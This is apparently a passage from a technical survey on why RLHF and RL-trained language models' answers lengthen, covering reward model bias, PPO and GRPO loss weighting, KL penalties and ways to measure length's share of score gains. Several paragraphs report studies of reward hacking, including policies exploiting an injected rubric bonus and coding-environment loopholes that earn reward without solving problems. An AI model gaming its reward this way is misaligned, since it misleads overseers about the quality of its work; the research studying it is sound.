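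Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, provide more encouraging evidence. They used DPO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of the KL coefficient. The exact solution can be turned around to recover the reward that a DPO policy implies:

$$\log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = t\,r(x,y) - \log Z(x),$$

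where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. The researchers sampled summaries from each trained model on new prompts and fitted a straight line relating the left-hand side to the length of the summary. They recorded $R^2$, the fraction of the variation that length explains. Length explained more in the smaller models, especially the one with 1 billion parameters. At every model size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small, meaning that the policy had stayed close to the starting model.

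The score rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_t(r)$. If the reward is linear in length and everything else that affects it is independent of length, this $R^2$ is the fraction of that variance due to length, which is also length's share of the next small gain in score. In the invented example with a constant reward per token, $R^2$ would be 86% at the start, 49% at $t = 1$ and 21% at $t = 2$. If all features were Gaussian, it would stay constant. So if length dominates early and other features catch up, $R^2$ should be lower at larger KL budgets.

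This support is only indirect. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, but in DPO each policy implies its own reward. Models trained with different KL coefficients may therefore have learned different rewards as well as moved different distances from the reference model. The evidence also compares KL budgets, not successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The regression pools prompts with different constants $\log Z(x)$, which affects $R^2$. Finally, a wider range of rewarded features did not mean better summaries, since win rates first rose and then fell as the KL budget grew.

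The exponential formula has no term for model capacity, so it doesn't explain the effect of model size. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, whether because it is small or because the KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point, relies more on simple features. Length would then come first because it is easy to learn. This is compatible with the covariance account, in which length comes first because it varies widely and correlates with reward.

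### Features that are easier to learn

Theoretical work on DPO supports the idea that models learn some features faster than others. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, trained Llama-2-7B to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a persona, such as an agreeable one, and "No" to statements that did not. They trained only the last layer, which makes the mathematics tractable. For each persona they measured distinguishability, the distance between the average internal representations of the two kinds of statement. The loss fell faster for personas with higher distinguishability.

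When a model learns several behaviours together, how quickly each one improves depends on the others. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two averages for behaviour $i$. Im and Li show that the first update is proportional to the mean of these differences, $\bar b$, and that the improvement on behaviour $i$ is proportional to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. A behaviour improves quickly if its difference is large and points in the same direction as the others. In experiments on pairs of behaviours, the one ranked higher by this measure improved faster.

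Im and Li studied personas, so applying their findings to length is an extrapolation. A model can lengthen its answers in the same way on every prompt, so the pushes towards longer answers probably add up, while those towards accuracy vary by subject. An update averaged over many prompts would then favour length even if accuracy had decided most of the individual comparisons.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning runs

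Later experiments have tracked when particular features start to increase rapidly during reinforcement learning. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. A larger language model, rather than a reward model trained on human comparisons, scored the responses against written criteria. The researchers added a known bias, a bonus of 0.5 for responses with one chosen feature.

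Onset here means the step at which the biased score had diverged from the original score and the favoured feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The bonus was the same size in every run, but the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. The odds ratio below describes the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in responses that did well on the actual task.

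| Training task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

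On each task, the features that went with good answers took off first. The covariance formula explains why. If $b$ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(b, r) = \mathrm{Cov}(b, r_{\text{task}}) + 0.5\,p(1-p).$$

The task reward adds to the bonus for a feature that occurs mainly in good responses, but it counteracts the bonus for a feature that occurs mainly in bad ones, so the bonus must outweigh it before that feature can increase. The task reward usually favors length as well, because longer answers are often more complete.

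In two further runs, one rewarding blessing phrases in instruction following and the other rewarding a particular format for health questions, the policy did not exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the features were too rare for the policy to discover, which would fit the factor $p(1-p)$. The evidence on timing comes from only six runs.

Exploitation usually spread fast once it began, as in the invented example. In five of the six runs, the frequency of the favoured feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

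The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, although under the formula a larger bonus should make a feature spread faster. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how hard the format is to produce. GRPO may also contribute, because it commonly divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which removes much of the effect of a larger bonus.

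How rare a behavior is at the start of training does not reliably predict when it will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on programming problems. The environment had loopholes that let a model earn the reward without solving the problem. Some policies that exploited a loophole more often at the start took longer to reach the point where at least half of their responses did. This time could also vary greatly for the same policy depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per problem, and it differed between repeated runs with identical settings.

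Sampling explains some of this. The exponential formula reweights all possible responses at once, but an actual update can reinforce only the responses the policy sampled. A feature that occurs in 1% of responses appears at least once in a group of 16 samples about 15% of the time, and in a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Deng and colleagues found that taking more samples per problem made the takeover happen earlier.

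A policy can also transfer a behaviour from one prompt to others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of training in which each update multiplies a behaviour's existing probability, much as the exponential formula does, and adds a term for what the policy has learned on other prompts. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the results of eight training setups for the larger one. The predicted and actual orders of the setups, from earliest to latest takeover, had a rank correlation of 0.85. Their results suggest that rare features tend to follow a predictable course, which depends on the whole training setup as well as on how rare the features are at first.

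### Early changes in format

Formatting can also come first. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward that required both a correct answer and a particular wrapper around it. They tracked changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks its internal activity into components that people can interpret. About 86% of the total strengthening of these components happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps, mostly in components related to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Components related to reasoning changed later.

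In a longer run, the share of responses with the wrapper rose from 11% to 98%, while accuracy regardless of format rose only from 30% to 41%. If the wrapper and correctness were independent and all the problems equally hard, the exponential formula would make wrapper use rise only about 1.3 times as much as accuracy at any pressure. It actually rose about eight times as much. Uneven difficulty would explain some of the gap, since only the format can still improve on problems the model always solves. But the wrapper is also a single habit that works on every problem, while correct reasoning differs from problem to problem. Writing longer answers is like the wrapper in this respect.

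The same order appears in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), where a model learned to translate problems into code for an optimisation program. Its rewards for format rose and levelled off early, while its reward for correctness continued to improve. The model's written reasoning grew longer as its accuracy improved, rather than in the early stage, and its code stayed about the same length. Both studies used rewards that a program can check, so they are evidence about how policies learn, not about the preferences of reward models. They suggest that policies first learn whatever habit is easiest to apply everywhere, which is length only when the reward favours it.

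## Other length curves, and length growth caused by the training algorithm

Length rises early and then levels off in some runs, but in others trained against a reward model, answers grew until training ended, grew until they reached the token limit, or grew and then shrank. Some of the growth can come from the way PPO or GRPO computes updates, even if the reward model doesn't reward extra words.

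### Length curves with a reward model

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts with GRPO and a reward model from the Skywork family. Answers grew longer throughout the 400 training steps. The table compares the models' results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, before and after training. Only the AlpacaEval win rate is corrected for length.

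| Model and benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Uninterrupted growth suggests that longer answers kept scoring higher, so length may have contributed to the gain until the end of training. The smaller model's results also suggest this, since it gained 19 points on the uncorrected benchmark and lost 6 on the corrected one. But the curve doesn't rule out that length grew as a by-product of the update rule while the score rose for other reasons. This is a real possibility here because Fein and colleagues found that newer Skywork models tended to give verbose mathematics solutions lower scores.

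In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B with PPO and a maximum length of 512 tokens. Average length approached the maximum when they used no KL penalty, and also when they averaged the scores of four reward models and subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Answers stayed shorter when they used the lowest of the four scores.

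Once nearly every answer is at the length limit, further gains in score must come from changes in content. The length curve flattens there even if the reward model still favours longer answers, so it looks the same as a curve that flattens because extra words no longer raise the score.

When Li and colleagues scaled rewards down for longer answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers lengthened at first, then shortened once performance had stabilised. They ended at 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, seven more than before training, and the model scored 92.8. Added length can hardly explain that improvement. However, the length term in the reward caused the fall, so this curve is not evidence that answers would shorten under an ordinary reward model.

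### Length under checkable rewards

In mathematics training, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. This requires no reward model, so the reward doesn't favour length for its own sake. Length still changes, and it can increase or decrease.

The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way, grew steadily during training. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) saw the opposite when they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. Without any length penalty, its answers shrank from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 within 1,000 steps and then stayed in that range. The average reward climbed from about −0.6 to 0.4 over some 4,000 steps, so it again kept rising after length had settled.

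Training can even lengthen a model's answers on one test set and shorten them on another. After Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with GRPO, its answers to the difficult AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, and accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. On the easier MATH500 set, answers grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 92.1%. The training limit of 16,384 tokens may explain the fall, because answers that hit it, mostly on hard problems, would usually have been cut off before the solution and marked wrong.

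A checkable reward can also favour shorter or longer answers indirectly. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, report that one reasoning model's correct answers on MATH500 averaged 3,518 tokens, while its incorrect answers averaged 11,519. Harder problems account for some of this gap. Under the covariance account, rewarding correctness will shorten answers if wrong answers to the same problem also tend to be longer, and lengthen them if longer reasoning solves more problems. Isolating the algorithm's effect requires a run in which every answer gets the same score.

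### How PPO can lengthen answers on its own

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The responses still grew longer, and the training loss fell as their length increased.

Their explanation begins with how PPO estimates advantages. If $V_t$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$, its error at that token is

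$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

and the advantage of a token adds up the errors from that token onwards, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is often 0.95. The reward $r$ arrives only at the last of the $T$ tokens, so if the critic's predictions change little from token to token, the only large error is the final one, $R = r - V_{T-1}$. The last token receives all of $R$, a token 20 places earlier receives 36% of it, and a token 100 places earlier receives less than 1%. Added up over the response, these contributions come to

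$$R\,\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda} \approx \frac{R}{1-\lambda},$$

or about $20R$ for any response of more than about a hundred tokens. Averaging the loss over tokens divides this nearly fixed total by $T$:

$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

With a reward of $R = -0.5$, a 100-token response has a loss of 0.1 and a 1,000-token response has a loss of 0.01. With $R = +0.5$, the losses are −0.1 and −0.01. Since training lowers the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. At $\lambda = 1$, every token receives the whole of $R$, so the average loss is $-R$ at any length and the formula no longer has a length bias. However, the critic's errors then accumulate over the response and can make training unstable.

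PPO can only change the probabilities of tokens that the policy sampled. It cannot lower the loss by choosing a length, so comparing losses does not fully explain the change in behaviour. The sampled tokens include the one that ends the response, which receives the full error $R$. If $R$ is negative, stopping at that point becomes less probable, and the next response tends to continue past it. Dividing by $T$ weakens the push against long responses, so short ones lose more probability.

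The argument's weakest assumption is that $R$ has the same sign as $r$. If every response earned −0.5 and the critic had learned to predict −0.5, its error would be zero and nothing would push length either way. Fatemi and colleagues reply that the critic's predictions start near zero and that a penalty on changing them keeps them between zero and the true value. This is plausible when every response earns the same reward. In ordinary RLHF, a response can score 1 when the critic predicted 2, so $R$ can be negative even when the score is positive.

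In a run with mostly negative scores, answers might therefore get longer early on, while the critic's predictions are still inaccurate, and stop getting longer once the predictions are accurate. That would look like the early rise and later plateau in length that Kutalev and Markoff observed.

Fatemi and colleagues also tested the other half of the claim, that positive rewards shorten answers, by training the same model with PPO on eight mathematics problems. Average answer length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. This is weaker evidence than the run with a constant reward, because if the correct answers to those problems were already shorter, rewarding correctness alone could have shortened the model's answers.

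### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO has no critic and gives every token in a response the same advantage $\hat A$, which is the number of standard deviations the response's score is above or below the group average. The original objective also averages over the response's $T$ tokens, so each token has the weight $\hat A/T$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this weighting reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones and penalises long wrong answers less than short ones.

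Suppose a group contains one right and one wrong answer of 200 tokens each, and one right and one wrong answer of 800 tokens each. If the advantage is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, each token has a weight of ±0.005 in the short answers and ±0.00125 in the long ones. The short wrong answer loses more probability than the long one, so wrong answers get longer on average. Right answers get shorter because the short one gains more probability. In this example the two effects cancel, and the average length of all answers doesn't change.

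*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to a GRPO update, so the length bias has little effect on training. The bias has a larger effect in GSPO, a GRPO variant that uses the probability of the whole response.

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard problems push training towards longer answers because most of the sampled answers are wrong. But GRPO's advantages offset the larger number of wrong answers. With one right answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.38, so right and wrong answers have equal total weight. Something else would have to make the weights unequal, such as the cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability, which might limit the large push towards the only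 right answer.

Liu and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation. At first, length rose with the reward in both runs. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth in length. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, as the four-answer example would predict, and its accuracy was similar. Neither run used a KL penalty (the coefficient was zero). Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the division by length.

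Fatemi and colleagues agree that GRPO lengthens wrong answers but dispute the reasoning. They note that a longer response has a larger denominator but also more tokens to add up. They are right about the total, since 800 tokens weighted at 1/800 have the same total weight as 200 tokens at 1/200. But the change in any one token's probability depends on that token's weight. Their proof that GRPO usually gives stronger reinforcement to the shorter of two correct answers relies on the same ratio of lengths, so the two accounts are more similar than the dispute suggests.

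Dividing by length also matters in RLHF, with below-average answers in place of wrong ones. Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL libraries, although it is not in the PPO formula. Li and colleagues used veRL for their chat runs. The objective in their paper does not divide by length, but their list of settings omits how the loss was averaged, so the algorithm may have contributed to the doubling in length.

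### The KL penalty

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL penalty is also a sum:

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

*ChatGLM-RLHF* subtracts the KL penalty from the response's score as a single amount, while Dai and colleagues subtract it token by token. If the policy has drifted by an average of 0.05 per token, 200 extra tokens add 10 to the sum. That lowers the reward by 0.4 points at $\beta = 0.04$ but by only 0.01 at $\beta = 0.001$, the value in Li and colleagues' chat runs, so the penalty would hardly have restrained length in those runs.

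In Dai and colleagues' experiments, PPO with a KL penalty produced shorter answers than PPO without one. This may be because the penalty adds up over tokens, but the penalty also keeps the policy close to a starting model whose answers were shorter. Only the second effect appears in the exact solution of the training objective. In that solution, the log-ratio of a response is $r/\beta$ minus a constant for the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt with the same score receive the same penalty whatever their lengths. In practice, longer answers receive larger penalties because a policy in training picks up small wording patterns that recur throughout its text.

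A KL penalty may also shorten answers drastically. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train the same reasoning model on four unsolvable problems, every advantage was zero, so only the KL term remained, and the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty, but this explanation is incomplete because a policy that has not yet moved from its reference model has no penalty at any length. Still, in runs where every answer received the same reward, PPO had lengthened this model's answers and GRPO shortened them.

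### Tests that separate the causes

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the ideal policy unchanged, so any effect on length must come from the algorithm. One can therefore test Fatemi and colleagues' explanation by running PPO twice with identical settings, adding two points to every reward in one run and subtracting two in the other. If they are right, answers will grow longer in the run with lower rewards, at least until the critic adjusts. If the lengths match, their mechanism is probably not at work. Their own experiments instead varied the difficulty of the problems, which also changes which answers earn a reward.

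The constant has to be added after any other transformation of the score. Li and colleagues passed their scores through an S-shaped function, and adding a constant before that step would change the gaps between answers' scores. The test is also uninformative if the software subtracts the average advantage in each batch, which removes most of the shift, or if the algorithm is GRPO, which subtracts the group average. *ChatGLM-RLHF* subtracts a baseline response's score for stability. This shifts the score by a different amount for each prompt, so it could affect length early in a PPO run.

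A stricter version gives every response the same reward, as in the run on unsolvable problems, so any trend in length comes from the algorithm, including its KL penalty.

For GRPO, the more useful test is to change how the loss averages over tokens. *λ-GRPO* (2025) compares the main options. Ordinary GRPO divides each response's weight among its tokens, while the DAPO variant gives every token in every response equal weight. Liu and colleagues recommend dividing the summed token loss by a fixed number, such as the token limit. A number close to the current average response length keeps updates at about their usual size, so a change in the effective learning rate doesn't confound the result. The division by the standard deviation should stay unchanged.

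If answers then grow more slowly while the score rises as before, the averaging caused some of the growth. If the length curve barely changes, the reward model is more likely the cause. Plotting high-scoring and low-scoring answers separately helps, because opposite changes in the two groups can cancel out in the average length.

When average response length plateaus, the token limit may be the cause. The share of responses that reach the limit is easy to record, and if it is substantial, training can continue from the same point with a higher limit. Renewed growth would mean that the limit had been holding length down, while if length does not grow, extra length has probably stopped raising the reward. Renewed growth does not prove that the reward model favours padding, because a higher limit also lets the policy finish answers that were previously cut off, and a finished answer may deserve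 its higher score.

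## Measuring how much of a score gain comes from length

Tests of the token limit and the update rule help explain why answers grew longer, but they don't measure how much of the reward gain came from length. Researchers can estimate this by comparing responses of similar length from before and after training, training a policy with a reward based only on length, or rewriting responses to change their length and scoring them again.

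### Comparing responses of similar length

Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into length bands 20 tokens wide. Within each band, they subtracted the starting model's average score from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each band by its total number of responses from both models. They call the result the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share that length does not explain.

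Let $p_b$ and $q_b$ be the shares of the starting model's and the trained policy's responses that fall in band $b$, and let $s_b$ and $s'_b$ be their average scores there. If both models supply the same number of responses, the total gain splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{p_b+q_b}{2}\,(s'_b - s_b)}_{\text{non-length gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\,\frac{s_b+s'_b}{2}}_{\text{gain from length}}$$

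The second sum is positive when responses move into bands with higher scores. This kind of split is called the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes it as a way to explain why two populations have different averages. For instance, two hospitals may have different death rates because they admit different patients or because they treat similar patients differently. Here, length corresponds to the mix of patients and reward to the death rate.

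Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, as the base for all their experiments. They trained each policy for 150 to 200 PPO steps and sampled 500 responses from each model on held-out prompts.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Non-length share, higher KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
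| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

Length accounts for nearly all of the gain on WebGPT, about half on Stack and nearly three quarters on RLCD. These figures are less precise than the decimals in the table imply. Average scores elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 for ordinary PPO, which differ from those in the table by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

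The researchers added the runs with a higher KL coefficient so that more responses from the two models would be similar in length. In those runs, the WebGPT policy averaged only 120 tokens, so the 15.1% figure is more trustworthy than the 2.0%, though it comes from training that changed the model less.

### Comparing successive checkpoints

Singhal and colleagues compared each starting model with the finished policy. This comparison can't show whether length drives the early gains and other changes drive the later ones, because it doesn't separate the stages of a run. Testing that requires applying the method between successive checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. An invented example with only two bands shows how much this matters.

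| | Short responses | Long responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80%, scoring 0 | 20%, scoring 1 | 0.20 |
| Checkpoint A | 30%, scoring 0.05 | 70%, scoring 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Checkpoint B | 25%, scoring 0.45 | 75%, scoring 1.45 | 1.20 |

Between the starting model and checkpoint A, the average score rises by 0.55. Within each length band it rises by 0.05, so the non-length share is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. The other 0.50 comes from half of all responses moving from the short band to the long one, where scores are one point higher.

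Between A and B, the average score rises by 0.45. Scores within each band rise by 0.40, so the non-length share is 89%. Comparing the starting model directly with B would give a non-length share of 45%, which is not accurate for either stage.

On a real run, each checkpoint should generate several responses to each prompt in the same held-out set, and the same reward model should score all the responses. Response lengths usually overlap more between neighbouring checkpoints than between the first and last, so comparing neighbours within length bands is more reliable.

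The drawback is that each step has a smaller gain, which is harder to distinguish from noise. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of 500 independent responses has a standard error of about 0.06 points. A late gain of 0.05 points would then be indistinguishable from zero, and the percentage of it not due to length would mean very little. Reporting the non-length gain in points, with a confidence interval, is safer than reporting only the percentage.

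### How length bands can mislead

If a length band contains responses from only one of the two models, we can't compute a reward difference within it. Setting the band's non-length gain to zero attributes any improvement there to length. Leaving the band out and rescaling the other weights assumes that the policy improved as much in the missing bands as in the rest. The choice matters a lot when training has moved most responses to lengths that the starting model rarely produced.

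If the length bands are wide, the non-length gain can include some of the effect of length, because the trained policy's responses can still be slightly longer than the starting model's within a band. On WebGPT, the score rose by 0.82 points over 130 extra tokens, or about 0.006 points per token. At that rate, a difference of three tokens within the bands could account for the entire non-length gain of 0.02. Narrower bands reduce this error but leave fewer responses in each band.

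The choice of weights can also change the sign of the non-length gain. Suppose that the shares of short and long responses go from 80/20 to 30/70, as at checkpoint A, but that the average score falls by 0.3 points for short responses and rises by 0.3 points for long ones. The non-length gain is −0.18 when weighted by the starting model's shares, +0.12 when weighted by the trained policy's shares, and −0.03 with the combined weights that Singhal and colleagues used.

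Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion of this kind of decomposition, and that small samples, badly specified models and specially chosen numbers do not fully explain the reversals. Computing the non-length gain with both sets of weights is an easy way to check for this. If the two results have opposite signs, the policy has probably improved at some lengths and got worse at others, which a single percentage would hide.

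Pooling prompts causes a further error, because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset. Suppose the starting model answers one prompt briefly and scores 0, and answers another at length and scores 10. Training then lengthens only the answers to the first prompt, which moves them into the long band and raises their score to 1. The average score in the long band falls from 10 to 5.5, which looks like a large loss of quality at that length, although only length has changed. Measuring both the score and the length of each response relative to the starting model's averages for the same prompt removes this error. Singhal and colleagues pooled the prompts in each band, so their figures may include some of this error.

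### What the length share includes

Even in a clean comparison, a score gain attributed to length can reflect a real improvement in the response. If a longer response scores higher because it includes another relevant fact, the method still counts that increase as a gain from length.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a study of what happens when a prompt assigns a model a persona, treats length as a mediator, meaning that the treatment changes length, which then affects the outcome. A confounder, by contrast, is a background factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and researchers normally want to remove its effect. RLHF also changes length, so subtracting the part of a score gain that comes from length removes some of what training did, possibly including useful content.

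The persona study adjusted for length by keeping only pairs of responses with a length ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 and, separately, by fitting a regression that included the difference in log length. Length accounted for part of the gains on role-sensitive tasks, but the gains were still clearly positive among responses of similar length.

Matching pairs on the same prompt would also suit RLHF because it avoids the problem with offsets. But it selects the prompts where training changed length the least, and training may have changed little else about the responses to those prompts.

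Another option is to set both models' response lengths directly. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to answer briefly, which cut its median response from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Its investment answers then contained the expected risk disclosures about 22 percentage points less often. When Han assigned the same length to the original and trained models, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points at 400 characters or more and was indistinguishable from zero at 200 or fewer.

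Shorter answers were thus enough to produce most of the loss. The result is somewhat uncertain because Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model wrote which responses.

One could have the starting model and the trained policy each write answers of about 100, 200 and 300 tokens, then compare their reward scores at each length. This fills the empty length bands, but it also makes both models write at lengths they would not otherwise use. A starting model that has to reach 300 tokens may pad its answers in ways that the trained policy has learned to avoid.

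### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward peaks at 1 when the response has the target length $L$, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They ran PPO on this reward with and without a KL penalty. For a comparison without training, they sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest.

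They then compared each method's responses with ordinary responses from the starting model. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are OpenAI models used in place of people, judged the comparisons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, with its average response length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
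| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so the first two rows are effectively tied. According to these judges, whatever the reward models had learned besides length did not visibly improve the responses. This result casts serious doubt on the three reward models and on win rates as evidence that a reward model works.

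Training on length must have changed something besides the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won 56% of comparisons with answers of 118 tokens, while the longest of eight samples won 48% with answers of 141 tokens. On RLCD, the trained policy won 64% at 98 tokens and the longest sample won 52% at 117. If the judges had simply favoured longer answers, the longest samples should have done better.

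Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or garbled text would take the policy far from the starting model, so under the penalty it may be easier to lengthen an answer by making it more descriptive. The weaker results without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation. The longest of eight samples may also often be long for a bad reason, such as rambling, which would make it a poor test of the effect of length. On Stack, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and had win rates between 57% and 59%, so length alone may have been enough there.

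The experiment measures win rates, so it does not show how much of the reward gain comes from length. One could estimate that share by scoring the length-only policy's responses with the learned reward model. If, for example, ordinary PPO gained 0.8 points and the length-only policy gained 0.6 at the same average length, about 0.2 points would come from changes that training on length does not produce. This comparison requires matching lengths, but on WebGPT ordinary PPO's answers were almost twice as long as the length-only policy's.

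### Rewriting responses

In a rewriting test, a language model lengthens each of the starting model's responses to about the length of the trained policy's responses, and the reward model scores both versions. The average change in score estimates how much of the gain the policy could have obtained by adding words.

The rewriter also changes things other than length, so Reber and colleagues rewrite each response twice and compare the two rewrites. In one sample, a hastily typed answer about the advantages of solid-state drives, the original scored 0.134, the longer rewrite 0.174 and the version shortened again 0.163. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a length effect of 0.040, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.010. The rewriter had tidied the list in the first rewrite and kept it tidy in the second, so the tidying affects only the first comparison.

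The same sample shows a weakness of the double rewrite. The first item in the shortened list is still longer than in the original, so some of the difference between 0.040 and 0.010 may come from length. Anyone using the method should measure the length of both rewrites and report the effect in points per token.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a sentiment classifier, which they treated as a reward model because its output should depend very little on length. They selected film reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. As the correlation grew, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a larger effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

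On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than the plain comparison. The researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. That may be too strong a claim about RLHF, because their rewriter was told to change only length, whereas a policy in training adds whatever raises the score. The rewriting test therefore comes closer to measuring the effect of padding, while length bands measure the combined effect of length and the content that usually comes with it. If length accounted for 0.5 points of a gain when measured with bands but 0.1 when measured by rewriting, added content would probably explain much of the difference.

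The result also depends on which responses researchers rewrite. Lengthening the starting model's responses is a different test from shortening the trained policy's, and Reber and colleagues found that effects measured in the two directions can differ substantially. Similarly, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a reward model's linear reliance on a feature, meaning the feature's coefficient in the best straight-line approximation of the reward, depends on the set of responses used to estimate it.

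Under the invented reward used earlier, $0.01\,\ell - 0.0001\,\ell^2$ for a response $\ell$ tokens longer than the starting average, twenty extra tokens add 0.16 points to a response of average starting length but subtract 0.04 from one that is already 50 tokens longer. A rewriting test on the starting model's responses would show a clear reward for length, even after training had reached the point where extra length lowers the score. So tracking the contribution of length through a run requires rewriting responses from each checkpoint.

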